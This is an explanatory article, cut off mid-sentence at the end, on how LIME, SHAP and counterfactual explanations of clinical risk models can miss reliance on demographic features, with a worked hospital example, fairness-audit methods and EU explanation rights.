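# Local and global explanations of machine-learning predictions, and how a correct flag can hide reliance on demographic features

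## What a single prediction's explanation shows and what it leaves out

A clinical risk model uses a patient's data to estimate the chance of a health outcome, which may be present already, such as an infection that no test has confirmed, or in the future, such as a heart attack within ten years. Many of these models are now built by machine learning, which fits a formula to the records of past patients. The formula often has too many terms for a person to follow, so researchers have developed methods for explaining what the models do. A *local explanation* describes why the model gave one particular prediction, while a *global explanation* describes how the model behaves across all the cases it handles.

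A model may correctly flag a patient, and a local explanation may accurately describe that prediction, even though the model relies on race, insurance status or a proxy for them across the whole population. Researchers disagree about how to detect this reliance. Some would explain each case, some would combine many local explanations into a description of the whole model, and some would allow only models simple enough for a person to read in full. Others would set explanations aside and test the model's behaviour directly.

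### Risk models, flags and demographic features

Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) write in *PROBAST+AI*, a checklist for judging studies of prediction models, that these models are mainly used in healthcare to support decisions about individual patients, such as decisions on further tests, referral, treatment or discharge. One of their examples is QR4, which estimates a person's chance of a cardiovascular event in the next ten years to help decide whether that person should change their habits or take drugs. They also report that most published models are of poor quality, and that fairness problems affect how well the models perform for certain groups.

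Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a survey of US acute care hospitals and found that 71% had predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year before. Roughly nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict risks or the course of illness for inpatients. About three-quarters (74%) had evaluated at least some of their models for bias, and 57% had evaluated all or most of them. These evaluations can involve very different checks, some of which would miss the problem in the example below.

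Before a score can change anything on a ward, someone has to choose a threshold. The system then raises a *flag*, an alert, for each patient whose score reaches it. A feature that adds a fixed amount to the score can therefore determine whether a patient close to the threshold is flagged, but it makes no difference to the flag for patients far from it.

A *demographic feature* is an input that records group membership or social position, such as race, sex, age or insurance status. Some clinical models use them openly. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) examines an equation that predicts five-year cardiovascular risk from twelve inputs, including ethnicity. With the other risk factors held equal, the equation puts the risk for Māori and Indian patients 13–48% above that for Europeans, and the risk for Chinese and other Asian patients 25–33% below it. Few doctors would want a heart-risk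 model that ignored age. In the same equation, each extra year raises the risk by about 7–8%, and removing age cuts the model's R² (roughly, the share of variation in outcomes it accounts for) from 0.30 to 0.08.

A model *relies* on a feature if its output changes when that feature, or a proxy for it, changes, whether or not that reliance is wrong. A *proxy* is an input that carries information about a demographic feature without being that feature. Zitnik (2025), in *Explainability and interpretability in medical AI*, a Harvard lecture, gives the standard example: a developer can delete race from the data to make a "race-blind" model, but the data may still include the patient's zip code, which can be a proxy for race.

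### LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations

The best-known local methods are *post-hoc*, meaning that a separate procedure computes the explanation after training. Many of these procedures do not examine the model's internals. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* (Molnar, 2025) describes how they alter some data, run the altered cases through the model and summarise the outputs.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple stand-in to the model around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many altered copies of the case by switching some of its features off, put each copy through the original model, and give the most weight to the copies closest to the real case. They then fit a short linear formula to the results, and the weights in that formula are the explanation. Formally, the method looks for the simple model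 *g* that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where the first term measures how badly *g* matches the original model *f* in the neighbourhood π of the case *x*, and the second is a penalty for complexity. In their illustration a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as pointing towards flu and the absence of fatigue as pointing away from it, and a doctor can set that against what she knows about the disease.

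SHAP is a *feature attribution*, a method that gives each input a number for its contribution to a prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way of sharing out a payoff among players who earned it together. The calculation starts from the model's average score over all patients. It then reveals this patient's features one at a time and records how far the expected score moves at each step. Since the size of a step can depend on what came before it, the method averages over every order in which the features could appear:

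$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is a set of features already revealed, and *v(S)* is the expected score once the features in *S* take this patient's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*. The average score plus all the SHAP values equals the patient's score. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only additive attribution with this property and two others: an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's SHAP value does not fall when a change to the model makes that feature count for more. For a linear model with independent features, the sum simplifies to the feature's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value.

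A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant whom a lender turned down on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. To find such a change a computer searches for a new case *x′* that keeps

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

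small. The first part pulls the model's output towards the wanted result *y′*, with λ setting how hard it pulls, and the second part, a measure of distance, keeps the new case close to the real one. The choice of distance matters a good deal. Wachter and colleagues prefer one that leaves most inputs alone, so that the explanation stays short. They tried it on a neural network that scored women's risk of diabetes from eight inputs, asking what would bring the risk score to about a half, and for one woman the whole explanation was a different insulin reading. Molnar considers counterfactuals well suited to justifying a single decision because they report real outputs of the model, whereas LIME and SHAP are estimates laid on top of it.

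### A worked example

Suppose a hospital's model has two inputs. *L* is a lab result, with the value 0 if normal, 0.5 if borderline and 1 if high. *G* is membership of a demographic group, 0 or 1. The model computes

$$\text{Score} = 0.10 + 0.40L + 0.20G$$

and flags a patient whose score is 0.45 or more. Each group has 500 patients: 300 with a normal result, 100 borderline and 100 high. All the patients with a high result need care, as do half of the borderline ones and none of the rest. These proportions are the same in both groups, so once a doctor knows the lab result, group membership tells her nothing more about who needs care.

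A model could still learn a weight of 0.20 on *G* from its training data. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, explains that if doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, the records will link being female with lower risk, and a model trained on them may reproduce the link. In the example, group 0 would be the underdiagnosed group.

The table below gives the result for each kind of patient. The SHAP values are distances from the average score, which is 0.32.

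| Group | Lab result | Patients | Need care | Score | SHAP value of L | SHAP value of G | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | normal | 300 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.10 | no |
| 0 | borderline | 100 | 50 | 0.30 | +0.08 | −0.10 | no |
| 0 | high | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | +0.28 | −0.10 | yes |
| 1 | normal | 300 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.12 | +0.10 | no |
| 1 | borderline | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.10 | yes |
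| 1 | high | 100 | 100 | 0.70 | +0.28 | +0.10 | yes |

A patient in group 1 with a high lab result scores 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.70, and the model raises a flag. The average of *L* over all patients is 0.30 and the average of *G* is 0.50. Revealing the lab result first moves the expected score from 0.32 to 0.60, a step of 0.28, and revealing the group then moves it to 0.70, a step of 0.10. Revealing the group first moves the expected score from 0.32 to 0.42, and the lab result then adds the remaining 0.28. Both orders give the same steps because the model only adds its inputs together and the two groups have the same mix of lab results. With a more complicated model, the steps would depend on the order and would need to be averaged over both orders.

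The explanation therefore attributes 0.28 to the lab result and 0.10 to the group. LIME would give a similar result. It fits a linear approximation to the model, and because this model is already linear, it would recover the weights, 0.40 and 0.20. A counterfactual explanation would be that a normal lab result would have lowered the score to 0.30 and removed the flag. A borderline result would have lowered the score only to 0.50, which is still high enough for a flag.

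A *demographic swap test* checks whether the flag depends on the patient's group by running the same case twice with only the demographic feature changed. With *G* set to 0, the score falls to 0.50, which is still above the threshold, so the flag stays. The patient needs care, the lab result is the main reason for the flag, and the model would have flagged someone from the other group with the same lab result. A doctor who checked this case would correctly find nothing wrong with it.

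The swap moves the score by 0.20, although the SHAP value for *G* is only 0.10. Both numbers are correct, because the SHAP value compares the patient with an average in which half of the people already belong to group 1, while the swap compares the patient with a member of group 0. In *Shapley Values*, Molnar (2025) warns against treating a SHAP value as the effect of such a swap. He also shows how much the comparison group matters, using a model that predicts the sex of penguins. When he compared one penguin with all the others, bill length contributed most. When he compared it only with penguins of its own species, its low predicted chance of being female was due mainly to body weight. In the hospital example, restricting the comparison to group 1 would leave the model unchanged but raise the average to 0.42 and give *G* a SHAP value of zero, because everyone in the comparison would have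 the same value of *G*.

### Correct flags that depend on the group

A borderline patient in group 1 who does need care has a score of 0.50, and the model correctly flags the patient. This time the swap lowers the score to 0.30, which removes the flag. Throughout the population, the model flags a borderline patient if and only if *G* is 1. Of the model's 250 correct flags, 50 (one in five) depend on group membership. Among all 300 flags, including the false alarms, the share is one in three.

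A flag raises three separate questions: whether the prediction is correct, whether the explanation is true, and whether the basis for the decision is acceptable. The 100 borderline patients in group 1 all have the same inputs, the same score and the same SHAP values (0.08 for the lab result and 0.10 for the group), but half need care and half do not. The explanation is equally true for the correct flags and the false alarms, because it describes what the model did and not whether the patient turned out to be ill. For the 50 who need care, the prediction is correct, but the decision still depended on their group, which has no bearing on need.

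The third judgement requires weighing reasons as well as numbers, because Moons and colleagues define algorithmic bias as a model benefiting or disadvantaging certain groups "without a justified reason". Wachter and colleagues similarly note that, in law, showing that a protected characteristic influenced a decision does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. In the hospital example a justification is hard to imagine, since need is the same in both groups at every lab result. Real cases are less clear. The developers of UTICalc, a tool for estimating the risk of a urinary tract infection in young children with a fever, included race because they had seen an association with infection in their data. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, recount that later analysis found this choice had encoded racial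 bias and perpetuated disparities in treatment.

SHAP does show the influence of *G* for the borderline patients. The group's contribution is larger than the lab result's, and an alert reader might notice this. A counterfactual explanation could easily miss it. The flag goes away if the lab result becomes normal, a change of 0.5, or if the group changes, a change of 1. If the method measures distance by adding up the changes, it selects the lab result because that change is smaller, and the patient would learn only that a normal result would have meant no flag. That is true, but it omits that belonging to the other group would have had the same effect.

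Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For five students, they asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade. Only the exam score had to change for the three white students, while the two Black students would have needed a higher score and to be white. The same network made all five predictions using race as an input, but someone who read only the white students' explanations would have seen no sign of this. Wachter and colleagues conclude that if a counterfactual changes someone's race, that person's treatment depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

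The gap is wider for models with different rules for different people. Zitnik's lecture includes a toy diagnostic model, credited to the computer scientist Hima Lakkaraju, that calls a man sick if he has a cold and a cough, and a woman sick if her patient ID number is above 200. An explanation of a sick man's diagnosis would list sensible symptoms and omit the absurd ID rule, which applies only to women. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a prediction from trusting a model, and pointed out that a feature can matter a great deal overall but hardly at all for cases close to the one being explained. A reader could work backwards from the first patient's explanation to the hospital model's formula, since a SHAP value of 0.10 in a half-and-half population implies a weight of 0.20, but only if the reader already knows that the formula is linear. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations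 Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove that for models with no limit on their complexity, such an explanation may reveal nothing about predictions elsewhere.

### The patients who never get a flag

The borderline patients in group 0 have the same lab results as those in group 1, and the same number of them need care. But the model gives the group 0 patients a score of 0.30 and flags none of them. It misses 50 people who need care in group 0 and none in group 1.

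| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 100 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 100 | 150 |
| False alarms | 0 | 50 |
| Missed patients | 50 | 0 |
| Share of patients in need whom the model flags | 67% | 100% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 100% | 75% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 90% | 90% |

A committee that reviews only the model's flagged cases will not find the 50 missed patients in group 0, no matter how many cases it reads or how carefully. Those patients are among the 400 people in group 0 who were never flagged. The committee would see 100 flags in group 0, all correct and all backed by a high lab result, and would find that a quarter of the flags in group 1 were false alarms. It could reasonably conclude that the model works better for group 0, and if it worried about unfairness, it would probably worry about needless follow-up in group 1.

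A *group audit*, which compares a model's flags or errors between demographic groups, would reveal them if the auditors chose the right quantity and knew which unflagged patients turned out to need care. Comparing accuracy would not work, because the model classifies 450 of 500 patients correctly in each group, with 50 false alarms in one group and 50 missed patients in the other. For screening, where the purpose is to avoid missing disease, Anderson and Visweswaran recommend comparing error rates, and above all *sensitivity*, the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. Their summary measure is the larger of the gap between groups in sensitivity and the gap in the rate of false alarms among people without the condition. For the hospital model, these gaps are 0.33 and 0.14, so the measure is 0.33.

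That figure is made up but plausible. When Anderson and Visweswaran trained four common kinds of model on the children's urinary infection data, with race as one of seven inputs, the same measure ranged from 0.29 to 0.54 before they corrected for fairness. The test set had only 387 children, so the exact values deserve some caution.

According to Zitnik's lecture, local explanations help people check whether the model made an individual prediction for the right reasons, and global ones help them judge whether the model is fit to deploy and whether it harms larger groups. One common way to get a global explanation is to average the sizes of many patients' SHAP values. A local explanation can also help reveal harm to a group, if it is for the right patient. For one of the 50 missed patients, it would start from the average of 0.32, add 0.08 for the borderline lab result and subtract 0.10 for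 group membership. Group membership would have the largest effect, and it would lower the score. But a hospital that computes explanations only when an alert goes off will never produce this one, because missed patients don't trigger alerts.

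## The case for explaining each prediction

A hospital could fill part of that gap by explaining its unflagged predictions as well. People who favour local explanations argue that even if a model is fair on average, a patient needs to know what the decision about her own care was based on to challenge it.

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer groups, makes this argument for consumers in general. Someone who cannot see how a decision was made cannot tell whether it was justified, spot an error or discrimination, or challenge the result. One of the paper's examples is a medical examination that comes too late because of a calculation error. The paper also quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that what people need to see depends on the right they want to use. Someone who wants an error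 corrected has to see the error, while someone objecting to discrimination has to see which factors went into the decision.

### Understanding, contesting and changing a decision

In their 2017 proposal for counterfactual explanations, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted an explanation to help the person affected by a decision understand it, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what would have to change for a better result next time. In their example, a rejected loan applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. If she already earns £46,000, the lender used a wrong figure and she can contest the decision. If the lender's figure is right, she knows what income to aim for. Researchers call changing the outcome in this way *recourse*.

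Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactual explanations work however complicated the model is, because the lender doesn't have to describe the model's internals. The explanation is short, an ordinary person can compare it with her own circumstances, and it reveals little of the lender's formula. They also saw value in offering several counterfactuals, since more than one change could usually lead to a different decision and the person may be unable to make the first.

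Recourse is probably the most fragile of these benefits. The advice holds only while the lender's model and the applicant's other details stay the same.

### Changing only the group

A counterfactual can show discrimination only if it changes the person's demographic group. For one of the 50 missed patients in the hospital example, the smallest change that would have produced a flag is a high lab result, so the explanation she receives would not include her group.

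She could instead ask for a demographic swap test on her own case. The swap would raise her score from 0.30 to 0.50, enough for a flag, so her group determined the result. She does not need to know the formula, choose a comparison group or wait to find out who turned out to be ill. But the test needs a group input to change. If the developers had deleted *G* and left in a proxy such as her zip code, she would have to guess that the proxy was the input to vary.

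A summary of the whole model can miss what this test finds. Suppose the hospital has two wards, with half of each kind of patient in each. The model adds 0.20 to the score for group 1 in ward A and for group 0 in ward B. Whether a borderline patient gets a flag still depends entirely on group. But each group now has 150 flags and 25 false alarms, and the model flags 83% of the people in need in both groups, so a group audit of the whole hospital would show no gap. The average size of the SHAP values would be about 0.14 for the lab result and 0.05 for group. These averages make group look like a minor factor and do not identify the patients who lost a flag because of it. Swapping the group of any single borderline patient reveals the problem. An audit of each ward would reveal it too, but only if someone thought to divide the patients by ward.

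### What European law requires

When Wachter and colleagues wrote their paper, lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people a right to an explanation. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and Article 22 generally lets them contest it. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in its preamble, which is not binding.

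In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled on such a case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The credit agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her showed very good credit. The court held that she had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result, so that she could contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

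That comes close to the counterfactual explanation of 2017. But the judgment does not specify whether a company must vary every item, including sex or age, or may choose which ones to vary. This matters a good deal to someone who suspects discrimination. Article 22 also restricts automated decisions based on specially protected data, such as ethnicity and health, so an explanation that revealed the use of ethnicity could itself support a complaint.

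The GDPR right covers the reasons for one decision. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the woman to receive more: the data used (date of birth, address, sex and so on), the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores the agency produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list would have let her check whether the explanation was true. The CJEU did not give her a general right to such a list. If a company believes an explanation would expose other people's data or trade secrets, it must give the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

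It is less clear how far the right applies in hospitals, because Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". The Irish law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* that the CJEU reads this broadly. A credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Article 22 seems not to cover decisions a doctor makes for herself after reading a flag and examining the patient, but it might if she follows every flag.

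Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right against the organisation that uses a high-risk AI system. Under the official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, someone can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken" if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. This too explains a single decision, and the article does not entitle her to error rates by group. BEUC hopes such explanations will also reveal biased data or poor validation. The wording does not plainly go that far, and BEUC wants the EU to issue guidelines on the point.

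On its face, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, confirms that amendments published in July left that date in place. Those amendments, adopted as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for systems listed in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, to 2 December 2027, but did not postpone Article 86. However, Article 86 covers only Annex III systems, and the postponed rules include those for classifying a system as high-risk under that annex. The amended Act also exempts systems that were on the market before the new date unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A patient who invoked Article 86 in late 2026 could therefore expect a dispute over whether it applied to her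 yet.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act may not apply to many clinical models. EU medical device law is listed in Annex I, which the article does not cover, although systems for triaging emergency patients are listed in Annex III, which it does. The article also does not apply where another EU law, such as the GDPR, already provides the same right.

EU law requires evidence about whole systems, mainly from developers. Once the postponed rules apply, developers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias and correct it. EU law now lets them process specially protected data for this purpose if other data would not be enough. Public bodies that enforce the right to non-discrimination can request documentation about a system from the market regulator, but Article 86 gives patients no equivalent right.

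### What clinicians want to see

A doctor who receives a flag, unlike a rejected applicant, still has to decide what to do. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, compare an explanation to a colleague's second opinion, which is more useful when the colleague gives reasons. They describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit counted as a strong sign that a patient would soon die. A doctor who saw that reason next to a high score might discount the score because she knew the priest had visited everyone in the ward that morning, but she could not do this from the score alone.

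The same article also presents the case against requiring explanations. Doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, and similarly they may not need explanations from a model that has worked well in practice. Explanations can also lead doctors to trust a model too much, a risk that researchers have studied in experiments with users.

Clinicians seem to want explanations, and there is some evidence about which kinds. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 nurses and doctors at two US academic medical centres. The survey used a neural network that takes 55 features and estimates the chance that a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Each participant saw five realistic but synthetic patients, all at high risk. Each patient came with a feature attribution, a counterfactual,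 and a rule listing conditions that were enough to keep the risk high even if other inputs changed.

Participants rated how much they agreed with statements about each explanation on a scale from −2 to +2. They also ranked the five features they thought most important for the patient and could revise the ranking after each explanation.

| Average result | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
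| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It helped me understand the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features whose rank the participant changed | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions scored highest on every measure, by small margins that were all statistically significant after adjustment for factors such as presentation order. When Brown and colleagues asked about each type again at the end, attributions kept a significant lead only on how much participants felt they had been influenced. Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see more than one type together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals. Doctors rated explanations as more important after using them, while nurses' ratings did not change. Most of these measures are self-reports, so they show what clinicians like, which may differ from what helps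 them decide well.

A preference for short explanations can make it harder to catch reliance on a demographic feature. Thirty of the 39 participants wanted attributions to list only the few most important features, and the attributions in the study showed between five and seven of the model's inputs. A feature such as insurance status could shift every patient's score slightly but never be shown because it always ranked eighth.

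### Causes in the model and causes of disease

A clinician may read "insulin prescription: +0.15" as meaning that insulin is making the patient ill. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) show in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that this reading can be badly wrong. They simulated hospital patients so that they knew what caused kidney disease in their data. They then trained a model to diagnose the disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescription. The model worked well. Given one patient with the disease and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the patient with the disease about 80% of the time.

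The SHAP values described this model but gave a misleading picture of the disease. Insulin was the strongest predictor because it stood in for diabetes, which was not an input to the model. Insulin itself had no effect on the kidneys. Smoking was a cause of the disease but ranked last, because it did its damage through blood pressure, which was already an input. Older age lowered the predicted risk, although it raised the actual risk, because the data covered only hospital patients, and older people are often in hospital for other reasons. A doctor who took the values as medical advice might stop a diabetic patient's insulin.

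This objection barely weakens the argument about contesting a decision, because the person contesting it is complaining about the model. If changing only a patient's group makes her flag appear or disappear, her group causally affects the model's output, and she can object to that without a theory of disease.

The argument from recourse weakens much more when it is applied to medicine instead of lending. A loan applicant who reaches the required income gets the loan she wanted, at least while the model stays the same. A patient wants to be well, and a change that lowers her score may not help her health or may harm it. Abgrall and colleagues hope that explanations will direct doctors to factors they can change, but a doctor would need separate evidence, ideally from trials, that changing a factor helps.

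The doctor's check of the model's reasons against her patient also becomes less reliable. In the simulation, the result for age looks like a fault, but it correctly describes the patients the model was built for. Carriero and colleagues point out that the same caution applies to simple models whose formula anyone can read. It also applies to demographic features. If race or insurance status raises a patient's score, it may be a proxy for something the hospital never recorded, such as years of poor access to care, and the explanation of the score cannot show whether it is.

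## The case for combining many local explanations

A hospital that explains all its predictions, including those that raised no flag, has a record of how the model treated the whole population. Some researchers argue that combining these local explanations is the best way to understand a complicated model as a whole.

The main reason to combine local explanations is that an explanation of a single prediction can stay closer to what the model did than one simple description of the entire model can (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019, *Explainable AI for Trees*). Thousands of accurate local explanations should therefore reveal the overall pattern and keep the individual detail.

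Long computing times used to make it hard to combine many local explanations. The number of possible feature orders grows so fast as features are added that programs usually have to estimate SHAP values from a sample of orders. Lundberg and colleagues found a fast way to calculate exact SHAP values for models made of decision trees, which are popular for data in tables, such as hospital records. For their kidney disease data, which had 333 features, they estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for ordinary SHAP values and over three years for a more detailed version that covers pairs of features.

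Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, proposed a "local-first" approach that uses rules instead of numbers. For each case, a program queries the model about similar cases and derives a rule that explains the decision. It then merges similar rules until a short list describes the whole model.

The invented hospital model has a score of 0.10 + 0.40*L* + 0.20*G* and a threshold of 0.45. Merging its local rules would leave two: flag anyone with a high lab result, and flag anyone in group 1 with a borderline result. The second rule makes the model's reliance on group obvious. But Pedreschi and colleagues want the final list to be simple as well as accurate, and a program that dropped the second rule would remove any reference to group while still matching the model on 900 of the 1,000 patients.

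The programme also assumes that similar cases usually have similar explanations. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that a model without this property has probably overfitted, meaning it has learned quirks of its training data and will do badly on new cases. The assumption seems reasonable for most of the population, but a model could satisfy it almost everywhere and still have a separate rule for a small group.

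### Averages and summary plots

The usual way to combine SHAP values is to ignore their signs and average their sizes. For feature *j* and *n* patients, the result is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\phi_j^{(i)}\right|$$

where φ is the feature's SHAP value for patient *i*. Analysts then rank the features by this number. Leaving the signs in would be useless for the hospital model. Group membership has a SHAP value of −0.10 for 500 patients and +0.10 for the other 500, so the plain average is zero. The plain average for the lab result is zero too, because SHAP values measure distances from the average score. Without the signs, the averages are 0.144 for the lab result and 0.10 for group.

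Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers with experience of explanation tools, and all ten used this ranking somewhere in their work. They then showed how much the ranking depends on how the SHAP values are summarized, using a model that predicts from 1994 US census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by average size but second by range, the gap between its lowest and highest SHAP values, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain ranked third by average size but was among the three most important features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for weekly working hours, which had a lower average (0.43 against 0.73).

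The hospital model has only two inputs, and its ranking also depends on the rule.

| Summary of the SHAP values | Lab result | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, all patients | 0 | 0 |
| Average size, all patients | 0.144 | 0.10 |
| Range | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average size, borderline patients only | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Average in group 1 minus average in group 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Every row is correct. A committee that saw only the average sizes would learn that the model relies mainly on the lab result and somewhat less on group. It would learn from the last row that group accounts for the entire gap between the groups' average scores (0.42 against 0.22), and the lab result for none of it. Group ranks first by size only among borderline patients, the ones whose flag depends on it.

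A *summary plot* shows every person's SHAP value for each feature, rather than one number per feature. Each feature has a row, and each person has a dot in that row, positioned by the SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value. Lundberg and colleagues drew one for a model that predicted deaths over twenty years among 14,407 Americans. It showed that being male raised the predicted risk, and that many medical tests changed the predicted risk little for most people but a great deal for a few. For the hospital model, the row for group would have two piles of 500 dots, one for each group, on opposite sides of zero.

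That is easy to see in a plot with two rows, but with hundreds of features, someone has to choose which rows to look at. Okeson and colleagues point out that this is why developers turn to rankings. When they showed seven of the developers four different feature rankings for the same model, most started looking for faults where the rankings disagreed. The developers also became less sure that they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped. Some doubted they would have time for such comparisons at work.

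### Comparing SHAP values between groups

The last row of the table comes from a method described in SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the SHAP software. Because a patient's SHAP values add up to the distance between her score and the average, the gap in average score between two groups is the sum of the gaps for each feature:

$$\bar f_1 - \bar f_0 = \sum_j \left(\bar\phi_{j,1} - \bar\phi_{j,0}\right)$$

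The left side is the difference in average score, and each term on the right is the difference in one feature's average SHAP value. The tutorial uses average scores because they are simple, and notes that the method also works with other fairness measures, such as gaps in error rates.

The method can find proxies. Suppose the hospital's developers delete *G* and add a neighbourhood code that matches the patient's group nine times out of ten, and the model gives this code the same weight of 0.20. The code's SHAP value is +0.10 or −0.10 for each patient, and averages +0.08 in group 1 and −0.08 in group 0. Comparing these averages shows that the code creates a gap of 0.16 between the groups, even though it is labelled only as a neighbourhood code.

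Combining local explanations can also reveal biases that cancel out on average. The SHAP tutorial simulates 10,000 loan applicants whose true risk of default has nothing to do with their sex. In one version, lenders under-record women's defaults and also understate women's job histories. The missing defaults lower women's predicted risk, because the model learns the lower recorded default rate through a shopping score correlated with sex, while the shorter job histories raise it. Women and men end up with about the same average score, so comparing those averages misses the errors, but comparing each feature's contribution for women and men reveals them. The errors still harm individuals, such as a woman who doesn't shop at the brand behind the shopping score and so gets the penalty for job history without the offsetting benefit.

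When the tutorial adds sex as an input, the gap that came from the shopping score moves to sex, while the gap from job history does not move. This separates bias in the recorded outcomes from bias in an input, which is a reason to include a demographic feature in a test version of a model when the final version will not use it.

However, the gaps cannot show whether a difference between groups is real. If reported income raises women's predicted risk, women may really earn less or lenders may have recorded their incomes wrongly, and the SHAP values would look the same either way. The cause is known in the simulation because the programmer wrote it in, but a hospital would need outside evidence to determine it.

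Comparing people in similar circumstances removes some of this doubt. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, matches applicants of similar merit from different groups and checks whether their explanations agree. nobias' *Fairness Audits*, the documentation for a software tool, describes another approach, which is to train a second model to predict people's group from their SHAP values alone. In the hospital example, its predictions would always be correct because the SHAP value for *G* is positive in one group and negative in the other.

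### Interactions that averages hide

All of these comparisons can fail when a feature's effect depends on another feature. In the two-ward hospital, where group 1 scores higher in ward A and group 0 in ward B, the SHAP value for group is +0.05 for half the patients in each group and −0.05 for the other half. Each borderline patient's flag depends on group, but both groups average zero, so the gap for every feature is zero. The second model could not predict anyone's group either, because the two groups have the same mix of SHAP values.

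Lundberg and colleagues developed *SHAP interaction values* for effects of this kind. These split a feature's SHAP value into a part due to the feature alone and a part shared with each other feature. For everyone in the two-ward hospital, the part due to group alone is zero and the part shared with ward is 0.05 in size. In their mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues found that the difference in predicted risk between men and women was largest at about age 60. The ordinary SHAP values for sex had not shown this clearly, because being male raised the predicted risk at every age.

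Interaction values therefore resolve the objection in principle, but an auditor has to look at the right pair. The kidney disease model's 333 features form 55,278 pairs. An auditor could manage to check only the pairs that include a recorded demographic feature, but would then miss a proxy that nobody has recognised.

### Counterfactuals by subgroup

A hospital acts on a flag, but SHAP values usually explain the score behind it. Counterfactual explanations address the flag itself, and researchers have found several ways to combine them.

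In *PreCoF* (2024), Goethals, Martens and Calders combine local explanations by counting the features in them. They generate counterfactuals for people who received an unfavourable decision and compare how often each feature appears in each demographic group's explanations. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), a survey of such methods, distinguishes two results. If changing the demographic feature alone reverses decisions, the bias is explicit. If other features appear much more often in one group's explanations, the model may be disadvantaging that group through proxies, and someone has to judge whether this is justified.

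The results depend heavily on how the program searches. In the hospital example, the nearest counterfactuals for unflagged patients change only the lab result, so a count of them would look the same in both groups. A program that searches for cases where changing *G* alone would flag the patient would find 100 among the 400 unflagged patients in group 0 and none among the 300 in group 1.

Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, try the same change on everybody instead of finding the best change for each person. Their method, FACTS, calculates a change's effectiveness in a group as

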